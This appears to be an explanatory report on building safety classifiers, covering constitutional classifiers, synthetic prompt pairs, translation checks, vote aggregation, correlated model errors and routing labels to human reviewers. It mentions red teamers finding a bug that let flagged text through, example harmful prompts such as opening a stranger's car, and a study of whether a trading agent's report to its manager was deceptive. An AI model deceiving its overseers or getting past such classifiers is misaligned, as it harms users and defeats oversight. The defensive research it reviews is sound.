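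Outsiders spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking the prototype to find weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. They exposed a bug that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. They also showed that the automatic grader sometimes wrongly credited long or loosely related answers with harmful detail. These findings were valuable, but they concerned the software and the grading, and offer little guidance on how to divide time between writing rules and reading examples.

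### Examples that don't match their labels

Sharma and colleagues also had a model invent new attacks to use as training data. Many of these attacks drew harmful-looking answers from the assistant, but the answers often had little to do with the original question. Training on such attacks lowered the classifiers' performance, so the researchers began comparing each answer with one from an unrestricted model and kept an attack only if the two answers shared enough information.

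To balance the attacks, the researchers generated about as many harmless questions on the same subjects, such as "Are chemical weapons banned under international law?" For the chemical weapons classifier, some of the supposedly harmless examples were too close to what the harmful rules prohibited, so the researchers left out all the data from this method, including the attacks. The method had improved an earlier classifier with different rules, so it can work when the examples are good.

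When Sharma and colleagues did use this data, it generally made up less than 2% of the training set. Mistakes in such a small part would barely change overall label accuracy, so it's better to read a sample from each source of data. If 10% of the examples labeled benign from one source are actually harmful, a reader who checks 50 of them has a 99% chance of seeing at least one mistake. That takes about an hour, and a team can do it before generating the rest.

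A reader should also check whether the examples reflect the team's policy. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) warns that a model asked simply for "unsafe" examples will follow its own safety training instead. For example, a bank might forbid its assistant to recommend investments and ask a model for prompts that break the rules. If the model returns requests for malware, the labels may be correct, but the classifier will learn nothing about investments. The paper also warns that some attempts at unsafe examples are so weak that they are harmless. A classifier trained to flag these will learn to block ordinary questions.

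A classifier can start out with a definition of harm that doesn't match the policy. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs from three versions of the same model. The base model, which had only learned to predict text, worked best. A version already trained to be helpful, honest and harmless did worse, probably because it had learned a broader definition of harm. It might treat any discussion of explosives as harmful, while the chemical weapons policy covers only some explosives. A version trained further to help with anything also did worse than the base model. Choosing the base model takes almost no human time, so a team should try it before paying people to correct errors caused by a mismatched definition.

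### A better design with the same kind of data

Anthropic's next version kept the method of generating data but changed the system around it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the classifier that read only the question with one that reads the question and follows the answer as the assistant writes it, because an answer that looks harmless alone may be harmful in context. They then added a first filter that uses little compute and passes only suspicious conversations to the more compute-intensive classifier. In the final system, this filter reads the assistant's internal activations.

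The table shows the results. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per million attack queries | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Earlier design | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter added | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
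| Final system | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

With so few vulnerabilities, the differences between the last three rows could easily be due to chance. The drop from the first row is more convincing, and it happened without any change to how the researchers generated training data. Having people correct labels for questions alone couldn't have had the same effect, because the missing information was in the answers.

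Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But the refusal rate was already 0.073% in Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier design, so most of the improvement comes from something other than the new design, such as different rules and cutoffs.

More generated data didn't always help. The filter that reads internal activity performed as well when trained on about a quarter of the dataset as it did with more. The 2025 classifiers had improved substantially with more data, but they were full language models, and the filter is far simpler. For future work, Cunningham and colleagues suggest generating examples that teach the intended boundary and using data that looks more like real traffic. Both would probably need some human judgment to decide where the boundary is and which traffic matters.

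### Pairs that differ only in intent

The dataset for HaloGuard 1.0, an open guard model from Astroware AI, centers on boundary examples. The model's constitution has 46 policies, 29 on harmful subjects and 17 on ordinary ones such as programming and daily life, divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory lists words it shares with legitimate requests and the legitimate requests a classifier is most likely to confuse with it, such as fire investigation for arson.

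A model then writes a harmful prompt and a harmless one together, keeping the subject and much of the vocabulary the same. For the locked-car policy, it might pair "How do I open a stranger's car without anyone noticing?" with "What is the penalty for opening a stranger's car?" As with the Qwen Team's bomb and cake questions, a model trained on these pairs can't use the shared wording to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

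The harmless twins take one of nine approaches, including legal, historical, scientific and journalistic. The instructions for each twin name four to six real laws, cases, agencies or similar references, and a search-based check during development found errors in about 3% of the citations. But a classifier might learn a new shortcut from these approaches and treat only scholarly-sounding questions as harmless. It could then flag an ordinary question from someone locked out of their own car. HaloGuard's dataset also includes other harmless examples, some based on real users' prompts, which should reduce this risk. A reader could test for the shortcut by rewriting 50 harmless twins in everyday language and counting how many the classifier flags.

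The developers also remove other shortcuts. Prompts written by a model tend to be longer and neater than real ones, so the developers have the generator imitate the style of real prompts and ask it for shorter texts than they want. They add the same disguises to harmful and harmless prompts so that the disguise doesn't predict the label. They also keep both halves of a pair, with all their variations and translations, in the same split. Otherwise the classifier could train on a harmful prompt and be tested on the other half of the pair, where recognizing the subject would help it.

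In the finished dataset, 35% of the records are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful subject, and 17% are ordinary. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, the smaller of its two models averaged an F1 score of 90.9 out of 100 on seven public benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best other open model. The other models differ from HaloGuard in many ways besides the pairs, so the result doesn't show how much the pairs contributed.

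Automatic checks handle most of the quality control. One of them rejects or rewrites harmless prompts that drift into practical instructions for causing harm. The developers log these cases, and when one part of the constitution keeps producing them, the developers suspect its wording or the prompt given to the generator. A person can then fix the source of the problem instead of the individual examples. It would also be feasible for a person to read one pair from every harmless or harmful subcategory before the full run. At a minute per subcategory, all 2,940 would take one person 49 hours, or a little over a work week.

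### Translation and the checks on it

When HaloGuard's developers extended the dataset to 46 languages, they at first translated only the harmful prompts. The classifier learned to treat text in other scripts as dangerous, and it classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty. The developers then translated harmless prompts too.

The balance then shifted too far the other way. Without limits on each language, harmless translations grew to 65.6% of the pool, by a rough early count, and the classifier began to miss more harmful prompts in English. The imbalance arose partly because the translating models refused some of the harmful prompts, typically 5% to 20% in each language. The developers capped how many examples each language could contribute to a subcategory and protected the original English prompts from removal. Harmless translations make up 44.7%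 of the released dataset.

A script can detect this kind of drift by tabulating examples by language and label after every run, without anyone reading the prompts. People are needed to decide what the balance should be and to investigate when one language loses far more harmful examples than the others.

The translations were harder to check. A model might soften a harmful request when translating it, so the developers had another model verify that each harmful translation kept the original intent. In a trial with Amharic, this verifier rejected 29 of 30 translations, but manual review and a separate check for refusals showed that the rejected translations were accurate.

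If the developers had trusted the verifier and translated 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts into Amharic, about 33 harmful prompts would have survived at the trial's rejection rate, along with nearly all the harmless ones, which the verifier doesn't check. The classifier could then have learned to treat Amharic as a sign of safety. Someone who reads Amharic could review 30 translations in about an hour, so this review is probably one of the best uses of human time in the pipeline. The sample is small, but a verifier that wrongly rejected fewer than 80% of accurate translations would be very unlikely to produce this result.

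The developers switched off the verifier for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. They still check for refusals and repetitive text, but neither check would catch a fluent translation that had lost its harmful meaning. A better test of the verifier would include 30 accurate translations and 30 that a speaker had deliberately softened. The team could then measure how often the verifier rejects accurate translations and how often it accepts softened ones, and could look for a different verifier instead of going without one.

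Other checks need the same treatment. The developers built their current refusal detector after finding a Swahili refusal stored as a harmless prompt. The old detector searched for English phrases, so it couldn't have found that refusal.

In a multilingual test, the smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in South Asian languages such as Hindi and Tamil and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages such as Thai, compared with 22.1% in English. The developers blame thin coverage, pointing in part to a lower share of harmful examples in these languages than in English. But the share is even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and for European languages other than English, and those groups had far fewer false alarms.

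The South Asian group also has the highest share of harmless examples close to a harmful subject, so adding more of the same may not help. The translations could be the problem. The developers never verified the translations of harmless examples, reasoning that a softened harmless request is still harmless. But a translation can also lose the detail that made a request harmless, such as the fact that the user owns the car. A Hindi speaker could compare 50 of these translations with their English originals in an hour or two, before the team pays to generate thousands more.

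## Labeling in bulk with models and combining their votes

Prompts written from a constitution come with a label, but prompts from real users have none, and those from older datasets were labeled under someone else's policy. A team usually has several models label the whole collection, or one model label it several times, and combines the answers by vote. Voting helps more when the labelers make different mistakes.

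Suppose three labelers are each right on 85% of prompts, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939

If three labelers are each right 85% of the time and make errors independently, their majority vote is right 93.9% of the time, which removes more than half of the errors. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 85% of the time, and the team has paid for two extra labels per item without improving accuracy.

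### Weighing votes

Some labelers deserve more say than others. If their mistakes are independent and the team knows that a labeler is right with probability p, the best weight for its vote is the log-odds of being right, a result that *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits to Nitzan and Paroush:

weight = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A labeler that is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, one that is right 75% of the time gets 1.10, and one that is right 50% of the time gets 0. One 95% labeler therefore outvotes two 75% labelers, but not three.

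These weights alone are enough when harmful and harmless prompts are equally common. Otherwise the team should also add the prior log-odds that a prompt is harmful. In the million-prompt example, 2% of prompts are harmful, so the total starts at ln(0.02 ÷ 0.98), or −3.89. Labelers that are 85% accurate each have a weight of 1.73. If two of three flag a prompt and the third doesn't, the total is −2.16, which is a 10% chance that the prompt is harmful. If all three flag it, the chance is 79%. When harm is rare, a simple majority can produce mostly false flags even if the labelers are good and independent.

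The 1979 Dawid-Skene model also allows a labeler to have different error rates on harmful and harmless items. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) explains that the result is still a weighted vote. A flag's weight is the log of the ratio of the share of harmful items the labeler flags to the share of harmless items it flags. The labeler in the million-prompt example flags 90% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones, so its flag has a weight of ln 90, or 4.50. Adding −3.89 gives 0.61, or a 65% chance that the prompt is harmful, which matches the share of its flags that were right in that example.

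### Estimating accuracy without true labels

A team usually doesn't know how accurate its labelers are. A label model is software that estimates this from the votes alone. *SkillAggregation* (2024) gives the steps of the Dawid-Skene method for LLMs that answer yes or no:

1. Give each labeler random starting accuracies between 50% and 100%.
2. Use the accuracies and the votes to calculate how likely each item is to be harmful.
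3. Recalculate each labeler's accuracies, treating those probabilities as the truth.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the accuracies stop changing.

*Data Programming* uses a similar model for keyword rules, which leave many items unlabeled. Each rule has a probability of labeling an item and a probability of being right when it does. The software looks for the probabilities that make the observed votes most likely, taking into account that either label could be the true one for each item.

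This works because independent labelers agree more often when they are more accurate. Suppose that two labelers have accuracies a and b, and that each is equally accurate on harmful and harmless items. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). This rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

With three labelers, the team can use the three rates of agreement to solve for the three unknown accuracies. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If a is A's accuracy, then (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64, so A is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for B and 70% for C. The team also has to assume that its labelers are better than chance, because labelers that were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree just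 as often.

*Data Programming* includes a proof that, under assumptions like these, adding unlabeled items reduces error about as fast as adding labeled ones. In five applications, Ratner and colleagues found that learned weights made the labels between 0.1 and 7.0 percentage points more accurate than a simple majority vote.

### When a label model rewards shared mistakes

The calculation goes badly wrong if two labelers share their mistakes. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, while B and C are right 70% of the time and always give the same answer. B and C agree on every item, and each agrees with A on 66%. The same equations now give these estimates:

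| Labeler | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 90% | 66% |
| B | 70% | 100% |
| C | 70% | 100% |

The label model would ignore A, the best labeler, and the final labels would be right 70% of the time. In a more extreme example from Ratner and colleagues, five labelers are copies of one another and are right 50% of the time, while five others are independent and each right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates the copies' accuracy at 100% and the good labelers' at 50%.

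Something like this may happen with real safety data. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) combined the judgments of 11 to 20 small language models. When the task was to pick the safer of two answers, majority vote matched the reference labels 69.8% of the time and Dawid-Skene only 54.8%. On a dataset of toxic comments, though, Dawid-Skene did better, with 73.5% to majority vote's 69.1%. A team needs some labels it trusts to tell which method works better on its own data.

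Software can also try to model the errors that labelers share. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) had six models label toxic comments. Majority vote was right 69% of the time. Weighting the votes as if the models erred independently raised this to 72%, and also estimating which models tend to vote together raised it to 79%. They also proved that weighting based on independence can keep producing wrong labels no matter how many labelers a team adds, even if each is better than chance.

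These methods still need a way to distinguish quality from shared bias. Zhao and colleagues normally assume that the strongest pattern in the scores reflects quality. This assumption fails if the strongest pattern is a mistake that all the models make. They suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right pattern when the assumption looks doubtful. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly concludes from theory that the judges' scores and disagreements cannot reveal an error common to all the judges without outside evidence or further assumptions.

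### How often models make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the most common answer from 100 people. For k labelers whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

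effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more labelers with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, no better than its best member, while independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items.

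Many of these sentences are ambiguous, so some "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. The panel was worth 2.0 votes on a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Rewording the prompt or adding randomness to the answers made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar.

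Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's main test, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different developers, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a benchmark question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Being from the same company raised this rate by only about two percentage points, and more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers.

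Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that helps explain why changing developers has such a small effect. If two labelers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the harmful prompts, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

share both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two labelers each miss 10% of harmful prompts. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same 1% of prompts. Gorbett and colleagues read true-or-false judgments from models' internal activity and found an average error correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those correlations, both labelers would miss 4.2% and 3.3% of harmful prompts, respectively. In this example, lowering each labeler's miss rate from 10% to 8% would help about as much as switching to labelers from different families.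 In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, switching families lowered the rate at which two models accepted the same false claim from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the activity, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that if all the models are wrong on 5% of items, no way of choosing among their answers can be right on more than 95%. In Kohli's main test, all nine models were wrong on 5.1% of items. In a smaller test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude, all got the same six of 46 hard science questions wrong.

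Most of this evidence comes from logic, science and general knowledge, so the exact correlations may not apply to safety labels. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) studies safety directly and finds models less reliable on subjective criteria and nuanced kinds of harm. Reviewers can at least investigate the cases where models disagree. But if models share a habit from safety training, such as treating any mention of breaking into a car as suspicious, they would agree with each other and reviewers would have no disagreement to investigate.

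Models may also favor their own writing, as they did in earlier research that Gorbett and colleagues cite. A model that both writes and labels the examples may therefore accept weak "harmful" prompts that another labeler would reject. Using a different model for labeling is a sensible precaution, although the two may still share other errors.

### What agreement filters keep and lose

Many teams use agreement to decide which labels to trust. Suppose a team has 100,000 items from older datasets, relabels them with an LLM, and keeps only those where the new label matches the old one. Of the 100,000 items, 90,000 are easy, and the old and new labels are each right 98% of the time. The other 10,000 are hard, and each label is right 60% of the time. All errors are independent.

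| | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kept, both labels right | 86,436 | 3,600 |
| Kept, both labels wrong | 36 | 1,600 |
| Dropped, labels differ | 3,528 | 4,800 |

The filter cuts the overall error rate from 5.8% to 1.8%, but it also cuts the share of hard items from 10% to 5.7%, and 31% of the hard items that remain have the wrong label. A classifier trained on this data would have fewer examples of the cases it most needs to learn, and many of those examples would be mislabeled. If the models' errors were correlated instead of independent, more wrong labels would pass the filter.

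The Qwen3Guard team kept hard items in the dataset and labeled them "controversial". After the Qwen models had voted on every item, the team split the data into two halves. On each half, it trained a strict classifier and a loose one by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, then ran both on the other half. Items on which the two disagreed were labeled controversial. The team then used another model, Qwen3-32B, to correct more of the labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes extra safe examples as making a classifier more permissive in one passage and stricter in another, so anyone copying this method would need to check which ratio produces which classifier.

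The controversial class was useful because public test sets differ in what they label unsafe. For the largest Qwen3Guard model, treating controversial prompts as unsafe gave an F1 score of 91.4 on the Aegis test set but only 68.9 on ToxicChat. Treating them as safe gave 76.0 on Aegis and 82.8 on ToxicChat. If the team had deleted the controversial items, users would have found it harder to adjust the classifier to their own policies.

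The strict and loose classifiers both learned from Qwen models' labels. If all the Qwen models flag questions about locked cars, both classifiers will probably flag them too, and the questions won't be labeled controversial. The main protection against such shared errors is the small human-labeled set, on which the combined votes had an F1 score above 0.9. A score that high could still hide a category of prompts that the models nearly always get wrong.

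DT-Guard's pipeline relabels older datasets with GLM-5.1. It also keeps some hard items, which Liu and colleagues labeled "Borderline" when three extra runs of the model disagreed. But that label may reflect the model's uncertainty about an item that the policy clearly settles.

Three runs of one model are also much weaker evidence than three independent labelers. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) found that separate answers from the same model to subjective questions stayed correlated even after controlling for another of its answers. The experts who checked DT-Guard's unanimous corrections are therefore very important, but it is unclear how much checking they did. The pipeline kept 58% of the original items and dropped about 797,000. In the published description, it drops an item only when experts reject a correction. At a minute each, that many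 rejections would have taken over 13,000 hours, so another filter or a shortcut probably removed most of the items.

Protect, a guard model for text, images and audio, relabels items instead of dropping them. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write an explanation and a new label, "Passed" or "Failed", for each text and image. They checked samples of the proposed changes and settled on a different rule for each medium:

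- For text, a label could change in either direction.
- For images, "Passed" could become "Failed", but "Failed" labels had to stay.
- Audio clips, which software had generated from the texts, took the labels of those texts.

Gemini's labels differed from about 21% of the original labels. Of the 10,079 text labels it changed, 9,738 went from "Failed" to "Passed". Avinash and colleagues had found that many old labels depended on keywords, so many of these changes were probably right. But if Gemini is too permissive about some kind of harm, the text rule lets that error into the data. The image rule blocks the error but also keeps old false positives. The published table lists 2,104 images for which Gemini's label was "Passed". These were presumably proposed changes that the image rule overruled.

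The researchers wanted a guard model that could detect what a transcript leaves out, such as an angry tone, and they generated speech with many emotions. But under the audio rule, each clip took its label from the text, so tone could never affect the label. A harmless sentence spoken as a threat would still enter the dataset as "Passed". The counts also include test items, so Gemini's mistakes may have been treated as correct answers in Protect's own test.

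### How the choice of labeler changes conclusions

Two labelers with similar accuracy can lead a team to different conclusions because they make mistakes on different items. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens in social science. They use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether by accident or on purpose. They took 37 labeling tasks from published studies, collected 13 million labels from 18 models, and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses. One might be that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

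The LLM labels led to a different conclusion from the human labels about 31% of the time with the best models and about half the time with the smallest. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one. The risk of a different conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humor to more than 65% for classifying ideology, and it was highest when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance.

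A dishonest researcher could make false findings much more common by choosing among the models and a handful of prompt wordings. Baumann and colleagues showed that this could produce a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and could reverse the direction of the difference in 68% of cases where there was one. A safety team could do the same by accident if it tried several labelers and kept the one that made its new classifier look best. The team could reduce this risk by choosing the labeler and prompt before seeing any results and reporting every combination it tried.

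The models in the study are now old, and newer ones probably lead to fewer wrong conclusions. But a model's accuracy on the task explained only 8% of the variation in the risk of wrong conclusions, compared with 21% for the nature of the task and less than 1% for the wording of the prompt. Good agreement between human labelers didn't predict a lower risk. So a team can't assume that a better prompt, or a task on which people agree, will make its comparisons reliable.

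Baumann and colleagues compared different models, not versions of the same one, but a vendor's update could have similar effects if it changes which items the model gets wrong. Suppose a team labels English prompts in March and Hindi prompts in June, after an update that made the labeler stricter. The Hindi prompts will look more harmful than the English ones even if they aren't. Recording the exact version and relabeling a fixed set of prompts after each update would reveal the shift.

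Human labels gave the best protection against false discoveries. Using only 100 human labels and no LLM labels reduced the false positive rate to about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when mixing human and LLM labels without a statistical correction. Corrections could bring false positives down to the intended level, but some increased the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. Small human samples also miss real differences. Even with 1,000 human labels, about 20% of conclusions were wrong.

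### Checking what the models agree on

Software can find some shared errors without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about two opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If a model marks both as true, one answer must be wrong. For safety labels, a team could ask in separate calls whether a prompt violates the policy and whether it complies. After correcting for models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of the errors that two models' written answers shared. The remaining errors were consistent, so this test would miss them. For example, a labeler would pass if it wrongly marked the locked-car question as violating the policy and also as not complying with it.

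To find those errors, a person has to label some of the items the models agree on, without seeing the models' answers. The experts for DT-Guard and the researchers who audited Protect checked changes a model had proposed. This can catch bad corrections, but not mistakes in labels the model left unchanged. Reviewers also end up judging whether an answer looks acceptable instead of giving their own. People have blind spots too, but their errors seem less closely tied to the models' errors.

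A random sample of 50 items would probably reveal errors as common as those Kohli found on unanimous items, but estimating how often the models err together takes more labels. In Kohli's data, the number of effective votes stabilized after about 200 items, which would take a little over three hours to label at a minute each. For rare harms, a team should make sure that enough of those items are harmful, because the models' misses may overlap more than their false alarms. If nine labelers provide only two effective votes, the team can drop most of them and spend the money elsewhere.

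Random samples may contain few cases where the policy differs from how a model labels by default, so the team should also deliberately collect such cases, such as the investment advice that a bank forbids or the fake-ID questions that a chemical weapons classifier should permit. To find them, the team can have the model label prompts without the policy, and have a person label the same prompts under the policy without seeing the model's labels. The prompts where the two labels differ become the test.

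The team then runs the labeler on those prompts with the policy included. If it gets 95 of 100 right, it is clearly using the policy. A score of 40 means it is mostly applying its defaults, and its accuracy on ordinary prompts is a poor guide to how it will handle the team's unusual rules. Running several models on the same test shows whether a vote would help. If they all flag the fake-ID question, adding another similar model probably won't change the result, but a clearer clause or a few worked examples might.

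## Selecting items for people and showing them model suggestions

A reviewer who takes a minute per prompt can check 6,000 prompts in 100 hours, or 0.6% of the million-prompt collection. A routing rule selects those 6,000. The team also has to decide what reviewers see, because a model's suggested label can lead them to repeat the model's mistake instead of catching it.

### Four routing rules

The most common rule is to send people the items the labeler has low confidence in. The team can ask the labeler how sure it is, or run it several times and count how often it gives the same answer. This rule finds close calls but misses confident mistakes. If the labeler wrongly flagged all 30,000 locked-car questions with high confidence, reviewers would never see one.

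Another rule is to send people the items on which two models disagree. *Safety Sentry* and CoPE used versions of it, and Google's method for ads looks for similar items with opposite labels. Selecting by disagreement misses the errors that models share, which were common in Kohli's tests.

A team can also use a second model, called a critic, to look for errors. The critic takes the item and the proposed label and estimates the chance that the label is wrong. For example, it might flag a label that does not apply an exclusion for the user's own car. But if the critic makes the same error as the labeler, it will rate the wrong label as probably correct.

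Finally, a team can take the cost of an error into account:

priority = chance that the label is wrong × cost of that error

If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 10, as before, a flagged question about locked cars with a 40% chance of being a false alarm has a priority of 0.4. A chemistry question labeled harmless with a 5% chance of being a miss has a priority of 0.5. A person should review the chemistry question first, even though the labeler is much more likely to be right about it.

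All four rules assume that the reviewer will do better than the model on the selected items, which isn't always true.

### How well a critic finds errors

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ACT as Human*, tested the critic rule on six public datasets of images, tweets and medical questions. Their procedure, ACT, has three steps:

1. A model labels every item.
2. A critic, which can be the same model or another one, reasons about each label and estimates the probability that it is wrong.
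3. People review the items with the highest probabilities until the budget runs out.

The researchers set the review budget equal to the number of errors. If GPT-4o mislabeled 30% of a dataset, people could review 30% of it, so a perfect critic would have led them to every error. The published counts imply the following results for three of the datasets.

| | Emotion in tweets | Irony in tweets | Questions about medical images |
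|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of items reviewed | 18% | 34% | 30% |
| Errors found by random review | 18% | 34% | 30% |
| Errors found with GPT-4o checking its own labels | 48% | 39% | 57% |
| Errors found with the best critic | 49% | 53% | 60% |

Critics clearly helped, but people still missed at least 40% of the errors. GPT-4o was barely better than chance at finding its own mistakes about irony, which is probably the closest of these tasks to safety labeling because the label depends on what the writer meant. A different model did much better on irony, but the table shows the best critic for each dataset, which a team wouldn't know in advance. Lin and colleagues suggest testing several models on a small human-labeled set, then using the most accurate as the labeler and the runner-up as the critic.

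On five of the six datasets, people reviewed between 10% and 34% of the items, and classifiers trained on the partially corrected data came within two percentage points of those trained entirely on human labels. For irony, accuracy was 60.7% with GPT-4o's labels alone, 68.5% after the review and 70.2% with only human labels. Reviewing another 10% of the items closed most of the remaining gap on four datasets.

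Reviewing the most suspicious items also worked better than a method with stronger statistical guarantees. That method picks items at random, favoring suspicious ones, and gives each correction a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection. On average this removes the bias from reviewing only some items, but an item with a 1% chance of selection counts 100 times in training. On photos of cars, the resulting classifier was right 11.5% of the time, compared with 86.0% when people reviewed the most suspicious items.

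The experiments treated the datasets' human labels as correct, so every reviewed item ended up with the right label. Real reviewers make mistakes and would have changed some correct labels to wrong ones.

### Repairing two logic datasets

Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, used a similar method on two non-safety datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. They checked 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS by hand and found that about 42% of the formulas in each sample were wrong. They then tested how quickly a reviewer could have found those errors with a model's guidance.

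The model reads a sentence, its formula and the meaning of each symbol. It answers "yes" if the formula is right, "no" if it is wrong, or "?" if it is unsure or the sentence is ambiguous. When it answers "no" or "?", it also proposes a new formula. A reviewer then checks the "?" items first, then the "no" items, then the "yes" items.

The results take the form of a curve showing how accurate the dataset becomes as the reviewer works through it. With items in random order, the curve is a straight line:

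accuracy = starting accuracy + (1 − starting accuracy) × share reviewed

FOLIO starts at 57.5%, so reaching 90% requires reviewing about 76% of the items. The model's ordering makes the curve rise much faster at first. The table shows how much of each dataset a reviewer has to check to reach 90%.

| Starting point and order | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original formulas, random order | 76% | 76% |
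| New formulas written by a model, random order | 61% | 29% |
| Model's corrections, checked in the order above | 20% | 5% |

Better routing accounts for only part of these reductions in review. On MALLS, having a model write new formulas lowered the required review from 76% to 29% before anyone chose which items to check. The equivalent in a safety dataset would be letting a model change labels on its own, which could spread any misreading of the policy through the data.

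The researchers also simulated a perfect reviewer who corrects every error at once. In their own manual check, two people trained in logic initially disagreed about whether a formula was correct on 9.1% of FOLIO items and 7% of MALLS items.

The model marked the formula as correct in about half the items, and more than 97% of those judgments were right. A model's confident answers may be less reliable on safety labels, which depend on what the team wants. Brunello and colleagues recommend checking on a small sample that the model rarely rejects correct items before using the method on a new dataset.

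### When people can correct a model

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of routing with real reviewers. It uses 3,957 questions from eight datasets, most of them related to overseeing AI systems. Some were about whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether an agent was behaving suspiciously, or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Others tested factual knowledge, reasoning or cultural knowledge. The researchers looked for tasks on which models did poorly, so the questions are harder than most items in a bulk labeling job.

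The study's 416 online raters made 35,613 judgments. Three people answered each question without help, and three answered it with each of two kinds of AI assistance. The most common of the three answers counted as the human answer. The table compares the unassisted human answers with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, as shares of all questions.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
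| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% of questions that people got right and the model got wrong the opportunity. The 15.5% that people got wrong and the model got right is the risk. A perfect router would always choose a correct answer if there was one, and would be right on 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0% of questions. For a real router,

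accuracy = model's accuracy + opportunity sent to people − risk sent to people

A router that sends people half of the opportunity and half of the risk gets 65.3 + 6.35 − 7.75 = 63.9%, which is worse than using the model alone. If it sent them half of the opportunity but only a quarter of the risk, it would get about 67.8%.

People were less accurate than either model in the study, but pairing a model with people was more useful than pairing the two models. On the test questions, a perfect router choosing between Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash would have been right 74.9% of the time. Replacing either model with people would have raised this to between 78.1% and 79.1%, because people and models shared fewer mistakes than the two models did.

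Opportunity and risk also varied with the kind of question. On household tasks with clearly specified actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet did better on safe tasks, correctly accepting 15 that people refused, while people correctly accepted one that Sonnet refused. A team with these results might have people check every task the model accepts, whatever its confidence.

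Whether to use human or model answers can depend on how serious each type of error is. In the insider trading questions, people and Sonnet judged whether a trading agent's report to its manager was deceptive. Where they disagreed, Sonnet had wrongly flagged 31 honest reports, while people had wrongly flagged two and missed four deceptive ones. Using the human answers would reduce the number of errors from 31 to 6. But if a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the weighted total would rise from 31 to 42. Shi and colleagues counted all errors equally, as did the tests of ACT and the logic datasets, so these studies don't show how well a router that weights errors by severity would work.

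### Why routing worked for fact-checking

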